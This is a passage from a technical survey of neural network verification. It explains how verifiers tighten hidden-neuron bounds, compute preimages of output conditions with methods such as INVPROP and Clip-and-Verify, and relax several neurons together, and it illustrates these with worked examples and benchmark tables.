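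Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get these constants, but *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the constants it gives typically grow exponentially with depth. For example, suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b as half the sum and half the difference, with biases large enough to keep every neuron on. The true ranges of a and b haven't changed, but interval arithmetic doubles their widths. After ten such pairs of layers, its intervals are 1,024 times too wide, while backward passes still give the exact ranges.

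Alpha-CROWN's hidden bounds suit this purpose well because they are much tighter and still take only seconds to compute. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier passes them to an MIP solver when the network is small enough.

Semidefinite programming, a slower convex relaxation that can capture relations between neurons, also benefits from tight bounds on hidden neurons. If a neuron's output h lies between p and q, the solver can add the constraint h² ≤ (p + q)h − pq, which gets stronger as p and q get closer. Wang and colleagues report that SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier, needs two to three hours on a graphics processor for a single property, so computing hidden bounds for a few seconds adds almost nothing to the running time.

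### Tightening bounds with a solver

A solver can in turn improve the hidden bounds. In optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT), the solver minimises and maximises each neuron's pre-activation subject to the constraints from all earlier layers. The usual order is the same as for backward passes. The program handles one layer at a time and uses the improved bounds in the optimisation problems for the next layer (*DCEmbed*, 2026).

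OBBT can keep the integer variables, which gives exact bounds if the solver finishes, or drop them and solve LPs. Either way, it solves two optimization problems per neuron. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that OBBT's efficiency also depends on the quality of the initial bounds. A fast method such as CROWN can therefore be useful even when a solver does the final tightening.

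*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches in a system called RefineZono. It computes initial bounds with DeepZ, tightens them with MIPs in the early layers, and switches to LPs deeper in the network, where MIPs become too slow. In the paper's small example, the goal is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. DeepZ alone shows only that the first output is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6, so the proof fails. Two MIPs raise the lower bounds of two hidden neurons by 0.5 each, and LPs then tighten the last layer. The first output is now at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, so the proof succeeds.

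RefineZono ranks neurons by the width of their intervals and the size of their outgoing weights, and gives the solver more time for those near the top. Stopping the solver early is safe because it still returns a valid, though looser, bound. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono took 14 minutes to verify images on which an earlier MIP method had not finished after several days. Singh and colleagues expected the same refinement to work with DeepPoly.

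*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the size of the MIPs by including only a few layers at a time. With a window of two layers, the problem for a neuron in layer 4 starts from the outputs of layer 2 and lets each vary independently within its interval. The window then moves one layer forward. This method loses the relations between neurons at the start of the window, but the problems don't grow with the depth of the network. The solver stops as soon as it proves that a neuron is stable, or after 30 seconds.

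Zhao and colleagues tested five sources of hidden bounds on 85 MNIST problems, whose networks had 756 hidden neurons on average. They passed each set of bounds to the same MIP solver, with 20 minutes per problem. They counted a problem as settled if the solver proved the property or found a violation.

| Source of hidden bounds | Unstable neurons | Average width | Starting LP bound | Problems settled | Average total time |
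|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 349 s |
| Alpha-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 346 s |
| OBBT, all earlier layers | 102 | 13 | −0.6 | 79 | 202 s |
| OBBT, rolling horizon | 102 | 12 | −25 | 80 | 155 s |

Replacing intervals with backward passes halves both the number of unstable neurons and the total time. Optimising the slopes nearly halves the average interval width again, but the MIP solver settles one problem fewer and takes about as long. OBBT treats ReLUs exactly and so removes most of the remaining unstable neurons, which no method that relaxes each neuron separately can do. OBBT over all earlier layers should in principle be at least as tight as the rolling version. Its intervals are slightly wider, probably because its larger problems are more likely to hit the 30-second limit.

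The window can also be too short. On one problem that no verifier in the annual competition had solved, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full version. Zhao and colleagues solved this problem in under five minutes with the rolling-horizon bounds.

These results took much more hardware than the fast methods need. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, alpha-CROWN computed its bounds in 4.9 seconds on one graphics processor, while rolling-horizon OBBT took 90 seconds with 512 processor threads. Even on these small networks, CROWN and alpha-CROWN settled more problems when the time limit was short.

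## Using output constraints to shrink earlier layers and the input

Ordinary intermediate bounds depend only on the input set and the layers before a neuron. A verifier can also use the output constraint. To prove F(x) > 0, it only has to rule out inputs with F(x) ≤ 0, so it can assume F(x) ≤ 0 and discard inputs and hidden values that contradict this assumption. The remaining ranges are smaller, so the relaxations over them are tighter.

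The preimage of an output condition is the set of inputs whose outputs meet it. The preimage of F(x) ≤ 0 contains exactly the counterexamples, so the specification holds when this preimage is empty. Other applications need the preimage itself. For a robot's controller, it may be the set of positions and speeds that lead to a collision one step later.

### Cutting the input with a linear bound

Suppose a backward pass gives a linear lower bound L(x) ≤ f(x) for every x in the input box. If we assume f(x) ≤ t, then L(x) ≤ t. This linear inequality in the input, called a cut, removes the part of the box where L(x) > t.

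For the earlier absolute-value network, f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 2, the preimage of the constraint f(x) ≤ 0.5 is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The backward pass gives the lower bound L(x) = (α₁ − α₂)x, so the part of the input range that L(x) ≤ 0.5 removes depends on the slopes α₁ and α₂.

| Slopes α₁, α₂ | L(x) | Lower bound on f | Cut from L(x) ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
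| 1, 0 | x | −1 | x ≤ 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | −x | −2 | x ≥ −0.5 |
| ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | none |

The first two cuts together give the exact preimage. The best slopes depend on whether the goal is to bound f or to remove inputs. Equal slopes give the best lower bound on f but remove no inputs, because 0 ≤ 0.5 is true everywhere. The slopes (0, 1) give the worst lower bound but remove the inputs below −0.5.

An upper bound U(x) ≥ f(x) gives a subset of the preimage, whereas L gives a superset. Every input with U(x) ≤ t also satisfies f(x) ≤ t, but other inputs may satisfy it too. In the example, U(x) = ⅓x + 4/3, which is at most 0.5 only if x ≤ −2.5. No input in the box is that small, so the subset is empty.

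In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) adapted an earlier over-approximating analysis to find inputs guaranteed to make an aircraft collision avoidance network produce a given advisory, but the subsets it found were too imprecise to be particularly useful. They instead divided the input into regions on which the network is exactly affine and solved for the preimage in each region. This gave the whole preimage in seconds, but only on two-dimensional slices of the input space.

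### What a bound under an assumption proves

If we assume f(x) ≤ 0.5, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This interval holds only under that assumption, since x can be 2 in the original problem. If a program stored the interval and later used it to bound f from above, it would conclude that f never exceeds 0.5, although f(2) = 2. The same error can occur between specification rows. Hidden bounds that assume class B beats the correct class may not hold for inputs where class C beats it. A counterexample only has to violate one row, so a verifier also can't impose the cuts from several rows on the same box at once.

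If the verifier assumes F(x) ≤ 0 and finds that no inputs remain, or that F is positive on all those that do, this contradicts the assumption, so the specification holds for the whole input set. If the proof fails with a lower bound of, say, −0.3, that bound still holds for the whole set, because every discarded input has F(x) > 0.

### INVPROP

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which builds the output condition into the backward pass. Let q(x) be an input coordinate or a hidden pre-activation. To bound it from below on the inputs with f(x) ≤ t, INVPROP computes a lower bound on

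q(x) + γ(f(x) − t), with γ ≥ 0,

over the whole input box. Wherever f(x) ≤ t, the added term is zero or negative, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on q(x). The multiplier γ sets how strongly the condition counts. Every non-negative γ is sound, and γ = 0 gives back alpha-CROWN.

In the absolute-value example, take q(x) = x and the slopes (0, 1). The expression becomes (1 − γ)x − ½γ, whose minimum between −1 and 2 is

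- −1 for γ = 0,
- −0.75 for γ = ½,
- −0.5 for γ = 1, which is exact,
- −3 for γ = 2.

INVPROP searches for γ and the slopes together by projected gradient ascent. Each bound on each neuron has its own γ and slopes, so the upper bound on x can use the slopes (1, 0) instead.

With an output condition, hidden bounds also depend on later layers, so a single sweep from the first layer to the last is not enough. INVPROP starts from ordinary bounds, tightens those of the last hidden layer first, works back to the input, and repeats the sweep until the results stop improving.

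A small network from the paper shows why the repetition matters. The network computes f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1) for x between −2 and 2, and its output must be between 1 and 1.02. The preimage is the interval from 0 to 0.01. In the first round, lower lines with slope 1 give 2x + 1 ≤ 1.02, so x ≤ 0.01, which is already the exact upper bound. The upper lines give 1.25(x + 2) ≥ 1, so x ≥ −1.2. The upper lines are tighter over this smaller range, and three more rounds raise the lower bound on x to about −0.014, −0.004 and −0.002.

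The largest gains came in control problems. Kotha and colleagues used a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose controller sets its acceleration, and computed which states would enter an obstacle up to ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds and returned a region with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, which does not use the output condition to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, took 43 seconds and returned a region 4,021 times too large. On the ten-step problem, repeated rounds reduced the region's volume by four orders of magnitude.

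These experiments also show when conditional bounds can be reused. The ten-step network ends with the same layers as the nine-step network and has the same target obstacle, so the bounds on the shared layers remain valid and INVPROP does not recompute them. One set of hidden bounds also works for every cut on the input, as long as the output condition stays the same.

A second test used a classifier with an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. The aim was to find the preimage, the set of inputs that the network would still confidently classify as familiar. A mixed-integer program took 26 minutes to find a region 1.47 times as large as the preimage. INVPROP took 4 seconds, but its region was 4.39 times as large. Splitting the input into four parts reduced this ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. The preimage was not convex, so a union of four convex regions fitted it better.

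The gains were smaller for ordinary robustness problems. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to alpha-beta-CROWN and compared it with DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that passes the same assumption to a linear programming solver. They tested each MNIST network on 50 inputs.

| Network | DeepSRGR | alpha-beta-CROWN | With INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 verified, 781 s | 45 verified, 7.4 s | 45 verified, 6.4 s |
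| 6 × 100 | 31 verified, 1,689 s | 38 verified, 6.7 s | 39 verified, 8.7 s |
| 6 × 200 | 31 verified, 6,178 s | 29 verified, 5.4 s | 30 verified, 1.0 s |
| 9 × 200 | 36 verified, 8,960 s | 37 verified, 3.2 s | 40 verified, 1.9 s |

On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, 116 problems were not immediately easy, and INVPROP raised the number verified among them from 48 to 54. This benchmark suits the method because a counterexample must meet several output conditions at once, and INVPROP can use them all as constraints.

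The main drawback is the amount of computation, since even a bound on a first-layer neuron needs a pass through the entire network, and each sweep must revisit every layer. Kotha and colleagues note that the computation needed to refine all hidden bounds grows with the square of the depth. They therefore applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers of the object-detection network.

### Clip-and-Verify

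A verifier that uses branch and bound may have to bound millions of subproblems, far too many to run a new INVPROP search on each. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) instead reuses the linear lower bound a·x + c that the verifier has already computed for the output. If the minimum of this bound over a box is negative, the verifier only needs to keep working on the part of the box where a·x + c ≤ 0, because the bound already verifies the rest.

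They use this cut in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. For each coordinate with a_i > 0, the new upper limit is

x_i ≤ −(c + the smallest possible sum of the other terms a_j x_j)/a_i,

unless the old limit was already lower. Coordinates with a negative coefficient get a new lower limit in the same way. One cut on n inputs takes O(n) operations. The verifier then concretises its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box, with no new backward passes. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues put this at 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds.

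Complete clipping keeps the cut itself and applies it to each hidden neuron's bound with a multiplier β. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 2, the cut is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, and we want an upper bound on z = x₁ + x₂. Without the cut, the bound is 4. Relaxed clipping lowers the limit on x₂ to 1.5, which gives 3.5. Complete clipping maximises

x₁ + x₂ + β(3 − x₁ − 2x₂)

over the original box. For β = ½ this gives 2.5, the exact maximum.

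The bound is a piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, here at ½ and 1. The algorithm can therefore find β without gradient search by sorting these points and choosing the best one, which takes O(n log n) operations for each neuron. With several cuts, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is sound but may miss the best combination. Zhou and colleagues compared clipping with a commercial linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and the solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

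Clipping is much faster than INVPROP partly because it does not search for new slopes, but this also limits what it can cut. In the absolute-value example, a verifier that had optimised its slopes for the lower bound would have L(x) = 0, which cuts nothing. Branch and bound partly offsets this, since each split leads to new linear bounds and new cuts.

The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time on verified problems for three competition benchmarks. In the relaxed version, the verifier splits a box and then clips each half with the cut from the whole box, which is usually more effective than clipping before the split.

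| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping leaves the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, with a reduction of 96% on the first. But on nn4sys it removes only slightly more subproblems than relaxed clipping, and the extra work more than doubles the running time. The number of verified problems rises by one on acasxu and stays the same on the other two benchmarks.

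Clipping made a bigger difference on harder control problems with a three-day time limit. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region of states, only the run with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Assuming that a hidden neuron is on or off can also provide a cut, since a linear bound on the neuron's pre-activation turns that assumption into an inequality on the input. With such cuts, the verifier proved 126 properties instead of 119 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 could be true. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* notes that clipping typically becomes less effective as the perturbation radius grows, because more neurons are unstable and their relaxations are looser.

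### BernBRS

Interval arithmetic can also propagate an output condition backward. In the absolute-value network, both hidden outputs are nonnegative and the output condition limits their sum to at most 0.5, so each is at most 0.5. It follows that x ≤ 0.5 and −x ≤ 0.5, which gives the exact preimage without slopes or multipliers.

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use this technique on networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. These are polynomials written in terms of control points, and the lowest and highest control points bound the function's values. The algorithm works backward in four steps:

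1. Use the output condition and the exact weights to narrow the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer, with all the other neurons at their most favourable values.
2. If a neuron's activation function is provably monotone on its current range, invert it by repeated bisection to narrow the pre-activation range. Otherwise, leave that range unchanged.
3. Repeat these steps for each earlier layer until they reach the input.
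4. Narrow the input box further with the linear cut L(x) ≤ t.

Albool and Shoukry prove that this never discards an input that meets the condition. The algorithm then recomputes the forward bounds over the smaller ranges and may repeat the process.

On the network from the INVPROP paper, intervals alone narrow x to between −0.02 and 0.02 and then make no further progress, while linear bounds approach the true range of 0 to 0.01. BernBRS therefore also needs the linear cut, and it splits undecided regions by input coordinate or by hidden neuron. It uses lower linear bounds to compute a superset of the preimage and upper linear bounds to compute a subset.

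The experiments covered image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Albool and Shoukry chose each output condition so that about half of the input box would meet it. They compared BernBRS with a method that uses CROWN-style bounds and splits only the input, and gave both methods about the same running time. In 108 runs, the CROWN-style method never certified any part of the preimage, and in 105 of them its superset was the entire input box.

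BernBRS did best on small networks. On an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it took 6 seconds. Its subset covered about 85% of the preimage, and the preimage made up about 85% of its superset. On the hardest CIFAR-10 classifier, with four layers of 500 neurons, it took 88 seconds, and the subset covered only 2% of the preimage while the superset was almost the whole box. The longest run took 176 seconds.

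The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from narrowing the ranges backward, because BernBRS also splits hidden neurons and the other method does not. There is no direct comparison with INVPROP because its published version handles only ReLU networks.

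## How tight single-neuron relaxations can get

Without extra information such as an output constraint, alpha-CROWN's bounds can't be tighter than those of an LP whose hidden bounds are as tight as linear programming can make them. They can be tighter than those of an LP with fixed hidden bounds if alpha-CROWN also optimises its own hidden bounds, l and u. On many networks, even the best LP bound is far from the true minimum.

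### Slopes as multipliers

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solution gives the best provable bound on the first program's optimum. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative number, called a multiplier, and adding the results gives another valid inequality. Solving the dual means choosing the multipliers that make this inequality strongest. By strong duality, the best multipliers give exactly the optimum of the original program.

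Take an unstable neuron whose output h has coefficient a in the expression that the backward pass is bounding from below. If a is positive, the triangle offers two useful inequalities, h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. Give them weights p and q that add up to a. Then

ah = ph + qh ≥ pz.

Writing p = αa turns this into ah ≥ αaz, which is alpha-CROWN's step. The slope α is the share of the weight on h ≥ z, with the rest on h ≥ 0. If a is negative, only the upper line helps, and its weight must be −a, so there is no free parameter.

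Salman and colleagues show that the backward pass computes such multipliers for a whole network, and that Fast-Lin and CROWN correspond to particular choices of these multipliers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best slopes give the LP's optimum when both methods use the same bounds l and u. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) derives the same kind of dual for beta-CROWN, in which each split neuron adds a multiplier.

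The equivalence holds only if the triangle's requirement that z stay between l and u already follows from the LP's constraints on earlier layers. It does when l and u come from backward passes. If l or u comes from a split constraint or an exact solver, the LP can use the restriction on z, but plain alpha-CROWN can't. Xu and colleagues note that the two methods are no longer equivalent once the verifier splits neurons.

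The slope search is non-convex even though the LP is convex, because the multipliers depend on products of slopes. For f(x) = max(0, max(0, x) − 1), the earlier bound was −α₂(1 + α₁). The multiplier on h ≥ z is p₂ = α₂ for the outer neuron and p₁ = α₁α₂ for the inner one, so the bound is −p₂ − p₁, which is linear in the multipliers. Slopes are still easier to search over, because each can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas multipliers in neighbouring layers constrain each other; in this example, p₁ cannot exceed p₂.

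A dual search, like the slope search, can stop at any time and still give a sound bound. Salman and colleagues point out that a solver working on the original LP cannot, because it approaches the LP's minimum from above. If it stops too early, the value it reports may be higher than the network's true minimum.

### Which LP alpha-CROWN can beat

In the earlier two-layer example, alpha-CROWN beat an LP because it improved l and u, while the LP had to use the old values. The fair comparison is with an LP verifier that also computes l and u by linear programming, one layer at a time. Salman and colleagues call this method LP-ALL. No alpha-CROWN bound can exceed LP-ALL's, and the proof goes layer by layer:

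1. In the first hidden layer, both methods have the exact l and u.
2. Suppose that, up to some layer, every LP-ALL interval lies inside the corresponding alpha-CROWN interval. Then every LP-ALL triangle also lies inside the corresponding alpha-CROWN triangle.
3. Now bound a neuron in the next layer. Whatever slopes alpha-CROWN uses, its lower bound is at most the optimum of an LP built from its own triangles, because slopes are just one choice of multipliers.
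4. Replacing those triangles by LP-ALL's smaller ones removes points from the LP, which can only raise its minimum. LP-ALL's lower bound is therefore at least as high. By the same argument, its upper bound is at least as low.

So the intervals in the next layer are nested too, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. It holds for any slopes, including jointly optimised ones. If every hidden bound had its own slopes and the search found the best ones, alpha-CROWN would match LP-ALL exactly. The argument does not cover methods like INVPROP, which also use the output constraint.

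The max network is the simplest example of this limit. It has only one hidden layer, so l and u are already exact, and no choice of slopes can give an upper bound below the LP's value of 2 for inputs between −1 and 1.

Salman and colleagues prove that taking the dual of the exact problem, with the ReLU equations left in place, gives the same bound as the best convex relaxation of each neuron separately. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions.

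### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how much this limit matters in practice. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take about 11 days on one processor at ten seconds per program. They ran about 100 million jobs in all on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

They compared LP-ALL with two faster methods. LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's fast dual algorithm throughout, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. LP-LAST uses that algorithm for the hidden neurons and solves an LP only for the output.

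The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify. Attacks and a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gave a range for the true value. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Networks labeled "attacks" were trained against gradient-based attacks, and those labeled "certified" were trained on Wong and Kolter's bounds.

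| Training | Hidden layers | ε | True robust error | LP-ALL upper bound | LP-GREEDY upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 10.2 to 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Normal | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Attacks | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Attacks | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 14.4 to 30.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
| Certified | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
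| Certified | 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

LP-ALL is always better than LP-GREEDY, but on the first four rows it is still far from the true error. In the network with a single hidden layer, l and u are exact, so the gap of at least 29 points comes entirely from relaxing each ReLU separately. On the networks with certified training, LP-ALL comes within three points of the true error.

The second experiment compared the largest l-infinity radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. It used ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks included fully connected ones with two or nine hidden layers and convolutional ones of various widths and depths.

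On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or against attacks, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 2 for all kinds of training. The gap was widest on a normally trained convolutional MNIST network, where the average radius was 0.0061 for LP-GREEDY, 0.0088 for LP-ALL and 0.0433 for the attack. LP-ALL's radius was 43% larger than LP-GREEDY's but only a fifth of the attack's.

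These ratios somewhat overstate how loose the relaxation is, because a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The sample was only ten images, and the search for LP-ALL's radius had a resolution of only about 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. But neither problem could plausibly explain a fivefold gap, and the same pattern appeared in the first experiment, which used a solver that treats ReLUs exactly.

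Salman and colleagues concluded that a "convex relaxation barrier" limits how tight the bounds from any method in this family can be, even if the method is made faster or better tuned. They added that this need not be a problem for certified training, which can produce networks on which even loose relaxations give accurate bounds.

They also suggested ways past the barrier, including splitting unstable neurons into cases and relaxing several neurons together. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound, which splits neurons this way, verified more images in many settings than methods designed to break the barrier with tighter relaxations, even when it was stopped early. It also beat a semidefinite verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

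### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that involve two or more neurons in the same layer. The max network shows what these inequalities can add. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of its three hidden neurons, with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂.

When either the second or third neuron is on, the other is off, and h₂ − h₃ = x₂ for every input. Their separate triangle relaxations don't imply this equation. At x₂ = 0, for example, they allow h₂ = 0.5 and h₃ = 0.

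Now consider the first and second neurons. Their pre-activations add up to x₁, which is at most 1, so the first is at most 1 − x₂. Since 1 − x₂ is never negative, h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂ as well. Together, the two facts give

y = h₁ + (h₂ − h₃) ≤ (1 − x₂) + x₂ = 1.

This is the exact maximum, while the best single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 2. Two constraints on pairs of neurons are enough to prove "y stays below 1.5", which the LP verifier could not do.

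Singh and colleagues built this idea into a verifier called kPoly in 2019. Given a region that jointly encloses the pre-activations of k neurons, it computes the smallest convex region that contains all the possible inputs and outputs of the group. Each neuron can be on or off, so there may be 2^k cases to combine, and the exact calculation is practical only for very small groups. PRIMA, a 2022 successor from the same ETH Zurich lab, approximates these convex regions, so it can handle more and larger groups.

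The choice of neuron groups also matters. A layer of 500 unstable neurons has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, so a verifier can use only a small fraction of them. It needs a heuristic to select the groups whose interactions are likely to affect the specification.

Salman and colleagues also mention relaxing a ReLU together with the affine map before it. In the max network, this would give h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂ by treating h₁ as a function of both inputs instead of only their difference. But it would still treat the second and third neurons separately, and its upper bound on y would be 1.5.

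### Balls and boxes

Single-neuron relaxations are particularly loose when the input set is an l2 ball. The ball limits the Euclidean length of the change to the input, so a large change to one pixel leaves little room for changes to the others. The backward pass accounts for this tradeoff when it concretises the final bound, because the dual-norm formula is exact for a ball. But the lines that replace the neurons depend only on each neuron's bounds l and u, and these separate intervals together form a box, which doesn't capture the tradeoff.

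The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius ρ has sides of length 2ρ. Each corner differs from the centre by ρ in every coordinate, so its distance from the centre is

√(ρ² + … + ρ²) = √n ρ.

The corners are 28 times as far away as the surface of the ball for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

To see how this affects a bound, suppose the pre-activations of 100 neurons fill a ball of radius 1 around zero, and we want an upper bound on the sum of their outputs. The true maximum is 10, reached when every pre-activation is 0.1. Each neuron ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is ½z + ½, and the sum of the outputs is at most

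½(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀) + 50.

On the ball, the sum in brackets is at most 10, so the bound is 55.

Most of the error is in the constant. Since max(0, z) − ½z = ½|z|, the constant only needs to be as large as the maximum of ½Σ|z_i|. That maximum is 50 over the box but only 5 over the ball. Replacing 50 with 5 gives an upper bound of 10, which is exact.

### SDP-CROWN

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, generalise this correction. Suppose the backward pass needs a lower bound of the form g · z + d on c · max(0, z), where z ranges over a ball of radius ρ around zero. For any coefficients g and any λ > 0, they show that

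d = −½(λρ² + (φ₁² + … + φ_n²)/λ), with φ_i = min(c_i − g_i, g_i, 0),

is a valid constant. A similar formula covers balls with other centres.

They derive the formula from semidefinite programming, but it is easy to check by hand. On the ball, ‖z‖² − ρ² is never positive, so adding λ/2 times it to c · max(0, z) − g · z never raises the value. The result splits into a separate problem for each neuron, and each problem has minimum −φ_i²/(2λ). In the example, an upper bound on the sum is a lower bound on its negative, so c_i = −1 and g_i = −½. With λ = 5 the formula gives d = −5, as before.

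SDP-CROWN takes g from alpha-CROWN's lines and optimises λ along with the slopes. It adds one parameter per layer. An ordinary semidefinite relaxation has about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons, and its running time grows roughly with n³. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new bound can be up to √n times tighter than the usual one.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, which is too large for ordinary semidefinite verifiers, SDP-CROWN reached a verified accuracy of 63.5% in 73 seconds per image. Alpha-CROWN reached 2.5%. Branch and bound raised this only to 5% with beta-CROWN and 6% with BICCOS, which also adds cutting planes.

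But a much simpler method, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, reached 47.5% in almost no time. A layer's Lipschitz constant limits how much the layer can stretch a change in its input. This worked only because training had kept the constants small, so the network suits any method that tracks Euclidean distances.

### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

On networks without such training, SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one, but SDP-CROWN can only represent ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the neurons' coordinate axes.

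For example, let x range over a disc of radius 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The possible values of (z₁, z₂) form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and z₁ − z₂ = 0.2x₂ stays between −0.2 and 0.2. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius √2, which lets z₁ − z₂ range from −2 to 2, an interval ten times too wide. In general, this factor can be as large as the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

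*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* addresses this with affine-image SDP-CROWN, which keeps the old box and ellipsoid constraints and also requires z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. In the example, this describes the thin ellipse exactly. For an l2 input set, the first layer's pre-activations are therefore exact, but later layers carry over any error from earlier ones.

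The method also optimises the coefficients g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN reuses the ones from alpha-CROWN. Alpha-CROWN chooses them for a box, and the best line over a smaller region may have a different slope.

With the map included, soundness requires a number σ at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of a matrix M built from W and the multipliers. Enforcing this exactly would take a lot of computation, because it would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step. The new method instead adds the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of M to that row's diagonal entry, and uses the largest total as σ. This total is never below the biggest eigenvalue, so the bound stays sound, and adjustable scaling factors make the bound tighter. The method works especially well for convolutional layers, where most off-diagonal entries are zero because two inputs interact only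 if some filter covers both.

The main test used five networks without Lipschitz regularisation, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives verified accuracy in percent, with accuracy under attack as the limit. The last column shows results for the new method combined with branch and bound.

| Network | l2 radius | Limit | Alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With splitting |
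|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

Across the five networks, the gain over the best earlier method ranges from 17 percentage points on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network to 57.5 on the MNIST network trained against attacks. That earlier method is SDP-CROWN on every network except CNN-A-Adv, where it is BICCOS. Adding branch and bound increases the gains to between 27 and 63.5 points. The multiplied Lipschitz constants verify nothing on any of these networks.

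Without splitting, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN took 7 to 8 seconds, and BICCOS took 104 to 147 seconds with a 150-second limit. On nine networks with Lipschitz regularisation, the new method's gain over SDP-CROWN was smaller, at 2 to 11.5 points, because a ball already described their hidden layers well.

In the tests on the five networks, the method applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, where it is exact. It also freed the coefficients g, and the paper's comparison of variants shows that each change tightened the bounds. Deeper networks may benefit less, because errors in the description of each layer carry over to the next. The method currently supports only ReLU networks. Its theory extends to l-infinity balls, but all the reported experiments use l2 balls, where alpha-CROWN is weakest.

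## Use inside branch and bound, for complete verification

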